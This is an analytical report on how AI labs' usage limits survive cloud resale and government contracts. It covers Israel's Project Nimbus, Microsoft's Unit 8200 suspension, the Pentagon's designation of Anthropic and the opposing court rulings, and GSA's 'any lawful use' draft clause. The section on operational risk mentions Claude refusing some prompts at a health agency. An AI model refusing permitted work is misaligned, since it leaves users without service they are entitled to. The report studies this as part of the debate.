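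Amazon Bedrock combines Amazon's and Anthropic's terms, so anyone who uses Claude there has to follow both companies' policies. Anthropic therefore has a direct claim against the customer and does not depend on Amazon's willingness to enforce Anthropic's policy. But Anthropic may still fail to notice a breach. When AWS was not passing on conversations, Anthropic might have seen that a customer was sending many requests, but not that they concerned artillery.

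The combined design is the best of the three for a lab that wants its safety policy to reach every customer, provided the lab can also see enough to enforce it. The distributor can still cut off a customer the lab wants to keep. A large buyer may also insist on a term allowing any lawful use, as the Pentagon did when it negotiated directly with OpenAI over ChatGPT in early 2026, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*.

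## Israel's cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft

The Pentagon sought any-lawful-use terms from AI labs in 2026. Israel's government had obtained similar terms from Google and Amazon in 2021, covering all their cloud services. The contract, called Project Nimbus, reportedly forbids the companies to cut off the state or limit how it uses their services. Microsoft served the same government under separate contracts and kept the right to enforce its rules, which it did against an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025.

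### The terms of Project Nimbus

Israel chose Amazon and Google over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM in April 2021, according to Ynetnews' *Israel picks Amazon, Google for flagship cloud project*. The contract is worth about $1.2 billion and runs for an initial seven years. It covers ministries, the military and many other public bodies, most of which cannot easily buy from other providers. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reported that the central bank, the airports authority and two state-owned arms makers must buy any cloud services they need from Amazon and Google, unless two government committees grant an exemption.

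Soon after the award, reporters asked whether the companies could shut the service down. Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at Israel's Finance Ministry, replied that "according to the tender requirements, the answer is no". He said the companies also could not deny service to particular government bodies, Communications Today reported.

Three later investigations filled in the details. Two are The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) and The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). The other is a joint investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published in October 2025 and carried by The Wire. Their evidence varies in strength:

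| Reported term | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Only "adjusted" terms of service apply, and the government may use any service in the companies' catalogues | Documented in a contract overview on Israel's public procurement website |
| Outside software sold in the Nimbus marketplace carries no "permitted use" rules | Documented in an Israeli contract document that The Intercept reviewed |
| Google sees little of how Israel uses its cloud and may not limit what the government moves there | Documented as Google's own reading of the tender, in an internal report from before it won |
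| The companies may not suspend Israel or restrict its use, even if it breaks their terms, and face financial penalties if they do | Leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, as described by The Wire |
| The companies accepted these terms more readily than Microsoft, which helped them win | Reported, without a named source |

The ban on suspension is very likely real, though its exact wording could contain exceptions. The contract is secret, so outsiders cannot check it, but Ganz described the same ban in public four years before the leak. When the journalists asked the Finance Ministry about the ban, a spokesperson said their claim that Israel compels companies to break the law was baseless, but also said that both companies were "bound by stringent contractual obligations".

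According to a Finance Ministry analysis among the leaked documents, Israel still may not resell the technology or use the services to break Israeli law or infringe copyright. The ban on breaking Israeli law is a weak check on the government, which can ask parliament to change the law.

Israeli officials wanted these terms because they feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would push the companies to drop Israel. Part of this worry is reasonable, because a central bank that runs on a foreign company's computers needs to know that its service won't suddenly be cut off. But a long notice period and help with moving the data would meet that need without making the companies give up every rule about what the customer does in the meantime.

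The contract also reportedly requires Google and Amazon to signal Israel secretly if a foreign court orders them to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to tell Israel. Within 24 hours, they must pay the Israeli government a sum based on the dialling code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). If identifying the country would reveal too much, they must pay 100,000 shekels instead. Google said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations was "categorically wrong", and Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality orders. Neither company answered whether it had ever made such a payment.

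### What Google and Amazon say

Google has repeatedly said that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work is "not directed at" classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. Its standard terms forbid uses that can cause death or serious harm.

This may be literally true but misleading. The "terms of service" could be the adjusted ones, which Israel keeps confidential. The acceptable use policy may also apply, but a second internal report, written after Google won the contract, described it mainly as a rule against material such as computer viruses and sexual images. Google's staff saw a "relatively low risk" that a government would break it. They also noted that any conflict between Google's terms and Israel's requirements would be interpreted in the customer's favour.

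In December 2020 a Google lawyer warned executives that the contract would be non-negotiable and that Israel could change it unilaterally. A human rights consultancy hired by Google advised it to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google had nevertheless made its full set of cloud AI tools available to the defence ministry. Google had estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to private companies.

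Amazon says much less. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024, to use the company's facial recognition software. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied this, replying that it had no "visibility" into what customers run there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. If that reply is accurate, Amazon would have difficulty noticing when Israel breaks a rule, and under the leaked terms it could not suspend the service even if it did notice.

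### Microsoft's suspension of an intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025 the same three news organisations reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use.

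On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in a message published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*.

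Smith said the reviewers had not opened the ministry's stored content. They relied on Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. So a platform can sometimes establish that a customer broke its terms without reading the customer's data, but Microsoft began this search only after journalists had told it what to look for.

Most of Microsoft's work for the Israeli military apparently continued. According to a Verge report carried by TechYes, No Azure for Apartheid, a protest group of current and former employees, said the company had disabled a small part of its services to a single unit and that "the vast majority" of the contract was intact. Smith's statement that Microsoft had disabled a set of services to one unit is consistent with this.

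The suspension also came too late to stop the unit from moving the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved its data out of Microsoft's cloud after the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to move the data to Amazon. No public document confirms that the recordings arrived there. The army uploaded the 3.5 million photographs more than a year before Microsoft acted, so they are not evidence of the move. They suggest that the army already knew how to use Amazon's cloud for intelligence work, which would have made a move easier.

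Microsoft enforced its rule on its own cloud, and the unit lost some AI services as well as storage. But if the sources are right about Amazon, the surveillance could continue with a supplier that had given up the right to object. Microsoft had also reportedly lost a large contract partly because Google and Amazon accepted terms that it would not. A hyperscaler that keeps its use rules can therefore lose business both when it bids for a contract and when it enforces the rules.

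### The role of employees and investors

Protesters at all three companies wanted them to stop serving the Israeli military. At Google, Jewish employees asked for a review of such contracts as early as 2021. In April 2024 staff held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 50 people it accused of taking part, and the Nimbus contract continued.

At Microsoft, No Azure for Apartheid credited the suspension to the sit-in it had held in Smith's office less than a month earlier. Microsoft had opened its review on 15 August, before the sit-in, so the sit-in cannot have prompted the review, though earlier protests may have made managers quicker to act. Smith said the Guardian's article had led to the review. Microsoft most likely acted because the article had exposed a specific breach that it could not ignore, and because its employees had made a quiet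 or slow response harder.

Investors have achieved less. In 2025 some Alphabet shareholders submitted a proposal, which mentioned Nimbus, for an independent audit of how the company checks whether customers use its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes that harm human rights. Alphabet's board recommended voting against it and said more oversight was unnecessary, partly because of Google's AI principles. Google had removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from those principles that February.

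The Nimbus terms were written to withstand this kind of protest, but Google and Amazon might have done nothing even under an ordinary contract, since neither has shown any wish to suspend Israel. The leaked terms also did not stop them from acknowledging letters, yet EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026) complained that Amazon had ignored its letters about Nimbus, while Google had kept promising to answer.

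### The prosecutor's email account

In 2025 Microsoft also faced the opposite accusation, that it had cut off a customer to please a government. On 6 February President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which was investigating Israeli leaders. Such sanctions generally bar American companies from serving the person named. In May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to an extract posted on the Nexa (2025) mailing list. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

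heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported that Smith denied in June that Microsoft had stopped or suspended its services to the court. His denial did not fully answer the accusation, which was about one official's account. Microsoft accepted that the account had been disconnected and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the episode, but maintained that the court had made the decisions about user access.

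Both accounts could be largely true. The court itself may have disconnected Khan because it feared Microsoft would otherwise have to stop serving the whole institution. We don't know whether Microsoft ever warned of this, and that matters more than who disconnected him.

A ban on suspension like the one in Nimbus would probably not have saved the account, because a contract cannot exempt a company from its own country's sanctions law. Israeli officials similarly noted that their demands about secret court orders "might collide" with US law, in which case the companies would have to break either the contract or the law. Such terms protect a customer well against a platform's managers and employees, but poorly against the government that regulates the platform.

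### What such terms could mean for an AI lab

No public document shows how Nimbus applies to models from outside labs, so its effect on them has to be inferred. For example, a lab might forbid mass surveillance, and an Israeli agency might want to use the lab's model to search intercepted calls.

If the agency found the model in the Nimbus marketplace, the ban on "permitted use" rules would conflict with the lab's policy. The lab never signed the Nimbus contract, so the ban would not bind it automatically. Google or Amazon would have to persuade the lab to waive its policy for this customer or leave the model out, in which case the lab would lose the sale. The greater danger is that a lab signs a platform's general distribution terms without noticing that they let the platform make exceptions for governments.

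The model might instead be part of the cloud's own catalogue, as Claude is on Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's and Anthropic's terms ordinarily both apply. Under Nimbus, Israel could argue that the adjusted terms are "the only terms that shall apply" and replace Anthropic's. Anthropic could reply that Amazon cannot waive another company's rights. According to Google's internal report, Nimbus is under exclusive Israeli jurisdiction, so if Israel sued Amazon over this, an Israeli court would probably decide the case, and Anthropic might not be a party to it.

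Even if the lab's policy survived and the lab learned of a breach, it would have to ask Amazon to cut off the agency. Amazon could owe Israel a penalty if it agreed, and could break its agreement with the lab if it refused. It would presumably choose whichever cost it less, which would usually mean refusing a small lab. The lab could instead withdraw the model from every Amazon customer, which might not count as a restriction aimed at Israel, but few labs would give up that much revenue to stop one agency.

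Safeguards that work before or during use would be more reliable than a right to suspend access afterwards. If a lab trains its model to refuse certain surveillance tasks, the refusals apply whatever the contract allows, though users may find ways around them and a government could demand a version without them. A lab can also make data retention a condition of access, as Anthropic did for its strongest models. An intelligence agency might well reject that condition, but the lab would then learn of the objection before the model was in use.

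A lab has the most bargaining power before it lets a platform sell its model. It can then demand that the platform disclose any customer contract that overrides the lab's policy, and exclude the model from such contracts unless the lab agrees. A leading lab could probably get these terms, because a cloud without its models would be less attractive to other customers. An agency that wanted such a contract could still turn to a less demanding lab, much as Unit 8200 reportedly turned to Amazon.

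## The Pentagon's order that contractors drop Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon could have bought from other AI labs that were willing to sell to it, much as Israel chose cloud providers that would accept its terms. Instead, it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered every company that does business with the US military to stop doing business with the lab. Two federal courts have since ruled on parts of the dispute, with opposite results.

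The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which relies mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. By January 2026 these customers had a looser usage policy than Anthropic's commercial one, which allowed them, for example, to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But their policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike without a human decision.

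In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing any lawful use, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made standard in January for the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake there could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to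 another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its affiliates or any other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

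Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, nobody who did business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

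### What the order meant for Amazon, Google and Microsoft

The last part of Hegseth's post was a secondary boycott, and it applied to all three hyperscalers. Since December 2022, they and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in total. Hegseth did not limit the ban to their military work. Read literally, his order required them to stop renting computers to Anthropic, selling Claude in their marketplaces and investing in the company. It was less clear whether they would also have had to sell their existing shares.

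This threatened Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. Its main Pentagon agreement, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, or up to about $50 million every six months. In the first half of 2026, cloud marketplaces brought in more than 150 times as much. Anthropic would also have lost the computers it rents from the three companies, and moving to Oracle would not have helped, because the order covered Oracle too.

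Obeying would also have been expensive for the cloud companies. Amazon's stake in Anthropic alone was worth many times its possible share of the Pentagon cloud contract. But a company that openly defied the order would have risked that contract, its other government work, and the goodwill of an administration that can regulate it. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they would have obeyed.

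They did not have to choose, because the Pentagon's formal letter to Anthropic, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, either directly or through a contractor, and contained no ban on unrelated business. The clouds then announced what they would do:

| Company | Commercial customers | Pentagon work |
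| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft (5 March) | Claude stays available, including in Microsoft 365 and GitHub | Excluded from that assurance |
| Google (6 March) | Claude stays available on Google Cloud | Google said only that it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects |
| Amazon (6 March) | Customers can keep using Claude on AWS | Amazon helps customers move to other models on AWS |

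All three companies kept selling Claude commercially, and none used these announcements to object to its removal from defence work. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation before its announcement. But on 10 March, Microsoft filed a brief asking Lin's court to suspend the designation temporarily.

The three companies read the law correctly, as the government later admitted. But Hegseth never withdrew his post, so by its wording they were disobeying him until Lin blocked it on 26 March. They had strong financial reasons to take that risk. No public evidence shows that any of them asked Anthropic to give up its two limits.

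### How agencies and customers reacted

Within hours of Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". By the end of the following week, the Treasury no longer had access to Anthropic's models.

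More than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic, worried or confused about what might happen to them if they remained customers, and investors raised similar concerns. Several law firms warned military contractors that they might want to reconsider their relationship with the lab. Contractors whose products used Claude began assessing how much they relied on it, and many looked for ways to stop using it.

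In the judgment's clearest example of a loss, a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. That agency has no role in warfare, but Trump's order covered it too. Trade associations told Lin's court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" among their members, some of which had to redesign products they sold to the government. Industry Trade Associations (2026) made a similar argument to the appeals court in Washington about the burden on contractors.

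Anthropic predicted much larger losses if all the measures took full effect. It expected to lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. Anthropic made these estimates for a lawsuit in which large losses would help its case, though the government offered no evidence against them. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the measures. Anthropic's growth in the third quarter doesn't show how large the losses would be either, because the boycott was still blocked.

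### Two laws on supply chain risk

On 4 March, Anthropic received notice of two Pentagon designations, each made under a different law. It challenged both on 9 March but had to do so in different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the newer law go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

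| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed in | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may use it | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| Whose interference counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where the exclusion applies | National security systems | An agency's contracts for information technology, including subcontracts |
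| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice required, but Congress must receive an explanation | Advance notice, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court that ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |

Both laws require officials to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither gives the Pentagon power over a contractor's private business. Even if both designations were valid, Amazon could still legally rent computers to Anthropic and sell Claude to a bank.

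### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

On 26 March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) barred the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's order "in any manner" while the case continued. Judge Lin also suspended Trump's order and the designation under the older law. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still switch to another supplier by lawful means.

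By the time Lin issued her final judgment in August, the government had stopped defending the boycott. It conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and argued that the court should therefore assume he had not meant to. Lin rejected this argument because Hegseth had written in unqualified terms that the ban took effect immediately, and because the government's lawyer had refused in March to agree to an injunction against it. She also noted that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban by quietly declining to award future contracts to companies that ignored it.

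On the designation itself, Lin held that the older law concerns covert acts such as hacking, and that a company openly insisting on a contract term is not an "adversary". The Pentagon also skipped steps. Its rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the only assessment was a four-page memo by Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote it on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures.

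Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memo, Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Lin cited *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over business terms could not involve speech. The government has more freedom to respond to its contractors' speech when it acts as an ordinary customer, but she held that ordering unrelated companies to stop dealing with Anthropic went far beyond a customer's decision.

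She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the measures took effect. Anthropic could have corrected Michael's claim that it might disable Claude during an operation by explaining that it had no access to models the Pentagon had already installed. The government no longer disputed this by the final stage of the case.

Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. But she set aside the designation, granted a permanent injunction and refused the government's request to delay it for seven days.

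### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation under the newer law. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. After the ruling, military contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts but could use it in other work.

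The D.C. Circuit gave its final ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. In their view, by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, Anthropic had created a risk that the military would not be able to use it as intended. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law does not require a bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

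Before the hearing, the judges had asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker thought the technical case for the designation would collapse if the judges read the evidence as Lin had. The majority supported that case on different grounds, reasoning that even if Anthropic cannot change an installed model, it trains every new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

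The court also upheld the breadth of the exclusion, reasoning that Hegseth could choose a complete exclusion because investigating every possible use of Claude by each major contractor would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. It rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice too. Anthropic had received the Pentagon's supporting material on 19 March, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June, so the majority saw no harm in the lack of an earlier chance to respond.

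Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the word "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, the law did not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Bot Mutiny reported that she also warned that whichever lab replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same designation.

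Henderson's reading is more convincing. Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definition they all pose the risk that Congress described. The law also requires that an exclusion be necessary and that the agency have no less intrusive option. These conditions could still protect other labs, but they did not protect Anthropic, even though the Pentagon could have excluded Claude only from the work that its two limits affected. Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary while the law's legislative history pointed to different threats. The technology trade body CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now have less certainty about what could make them a supply chain risk.

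### Where the courts disagree

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the wording of the two laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older, narrower definition. It also reviewed a narrower exclusion, while Lin had to rule on Trump's government-wide ban and the boycott too, which were both harder to justify as protection for military systems.

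The courts disagree about motive. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's finding. But Anthropic had already been speaking publicly about the issue, and the boycott did nothing to make Claude more reliable for soldiers, which supports Lin's. Most likely the refusal triggered the measures, and anger at Anthropic's public stance made them broader.

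The D.C. Circuit's explanation is worse for labs that want to set their own rules, because it would let the Pentagon lawfully exclude a lab because of the limits themselves. If Lin is right that the Pentagon illegally retaliated against speech, a lab that keeps its limits could sue over similar treatment.

### Could a vendor's limits fail the military in an operation?

The government's best argument is that soldiers need to know in advance whether their tools will work. A commander cannot stop mid-operation to check whether a company's usage policy allows a task. Some of Anthropic's restrictions are trained into Claude, so it could refuse a request without anyone at the company deciding that it should. This had already happened at a public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts in 2025.

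Michael gave two further reasons for concern. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic told Pentagon officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. News reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Maduro. Michael wrote that the conversation raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would cause its software to stop working.

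Refusing to buy from Anthropic would not have removed all these risks, because contractors could still build Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon. Another argument, from democracy, is that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks, a view of the majority quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, while fifteen briefs supported Anthropic.

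Anthropic had answers to most of this. The public health agency had been using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation its executive had asked about, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version and decide whether to install it. The two limits had been in place throughout Anthropic's work with the Pentagon, which had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. Anthropic only declined to sell Claude for two purposes and did not dispute the military's right to make its own decisions.

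Anthropic could also point to the government's own behaviour. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin thought that nobody who feared sabotage would act this way. She also thought the designation contradicted Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential. That argument is weaker, because a military that depends on a product has more reason to worry about the limits its supplier sets.

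The government's argument justifies buying a different model and gives some support to keeping Claude out of weapons systems that contractors build, but it is not a reason to stop Amazon from renting computers to Anthropic. Tests before installation cannot cover every situation that arises in a war, so Claude could refuse unexpectedly. But other labs' models could too, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

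### The appeals and the Pentagon's use of Claude

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the conflict with Lin's judgment also make a rehearing more plausible.

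The government appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After her August judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that another appeal was likely. A higher court could still reverse her rulings on the designation and on speech. The government would find it harder to revive the boycott, because it had conceded that no statute allowed one.

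The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force. In early March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a deadline that passed in early September. But Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Whether Anthropic's policy stayed independent

Anthropic's two limits were independent if the test is whether it would have kept them without the threat. The limits existed long before Hegseth's ultimatum, and Anthropic refused to drop them even though refusing could have cost it billions of dollars. It lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain as a result.

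Anthropic's concessions are harder to judge. It gave up some restrictions after the Pentagon demanded the removal of all of them, but Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute became public in early 2026. If Anthropic made the concessions before then, the only risk in refusing was losing a customer, and accepting looser terms to win a sale is a company's own commercial choice. Concessions made after 24 February would be different. Anthropic sent Michael at least one more draft after the posts, and he called it close to a deal. Lin did not quote the draft, so the public does not know whether Anthropic offered to soften its two limits or Michael moved towards accepting them.

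In the same month, Anthropic weakened another part of its safety policy by dropping its unilateral commitment to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. It said that if careful labs paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic published the change on 24 February, the day of the ultimatum, but no public evidence links it to the Pentagon's demands. Those demands concerned what customers could do with Claude, not when Anthropic should stop training models, and Lin's judgment does not mention the pause commitment. The shared date is weak evidence of a connection, because Anthropic almost certainly began work on the new policy well before Hegseth's meeting.

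Anthropic could resist partly because of its size. It could afford two lawsuits at once, and its cloud providers had invested too much in it to drop it over a post on X. A small lab with the same two limits might have lost its cloud host within days, before a court had considered its case.

Hegseth's public announcement of the boycott also helped Anthropic. Lin could block the boycott within a month because Hegseth had written down exactly what he was ordering and to whom it applied. If officials had instead told cloud providers privately that dealing with Anthropic would count against them in the next round of contracts, Anthropic would have had very little evidence to show a court.

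## Government contracts that demand "any lawful use"

Hegseth's boycott targeted Anthropic, but a government can also pressure every lab at once by changing its purchasing terms. If it signs only contracts that allow any lawful use, a lab with stricter rules has to waive them or lose the sale. The lab would have trouble suing over this, because a customer is normally free to decide what to buy.

### The Pentagon's rule

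Hegseth introduced an "any lawful use" rule on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. Without naming any lab, he wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services. That includes contracts with resellers and cloud providers, so a lab cannot avoid the term by selling through someone else. Defense One (2026) interpreted the rule to mean that AI would have to meet only the legal standard for military force in general, rather than a higher standard specific to AI.

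Other instructions in the memo make it harder for a lab to refuse these terms. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers, which leaves little time to negotiate limits for each model. He also told program managers to build systems in which one company's parts can be quickly replaced with another's. This is sensible engineering, but it makes it easier to drop a lab that won't change its policy.

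In June President Trump went further, directing agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw this as an attempt to prevent more disputes like the one with Anthropic. Under this instruction, a lab could accept every lawful use and still lose its contracts if officials disliked something else it did.

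### The draft clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a marketplace from which federal agencies order commercial products. These contracts usually include vendors' standard licence terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). On 6 March, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA proposed an AI clause that would override vendors' terms.

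The main provisions of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have affected a lab's safety policy as follows:

| Subject | Wording of the March draft | Consequence for the lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | An "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" for "any lawful Government purpose" | An agency that ignored the lab's usage policy would keep its licence until the contract ended |
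| Refusals | The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a company's "discretionary policies" | The lab could not block a lawful request merely because its policy forbade it |
| Conflicting terms | "this clause controls" | The agency could disregard the lab's terms of service |
| Responsibility | The contractor "is responsible for the Service Provider's adherence to this clause" | A reseller would have to answer for the lab's conduct |
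| Monitoring | Staff may review government data only as "strictly necessary" to provide the system or respond to incidents | The lab would have difficulty looking for misuse |

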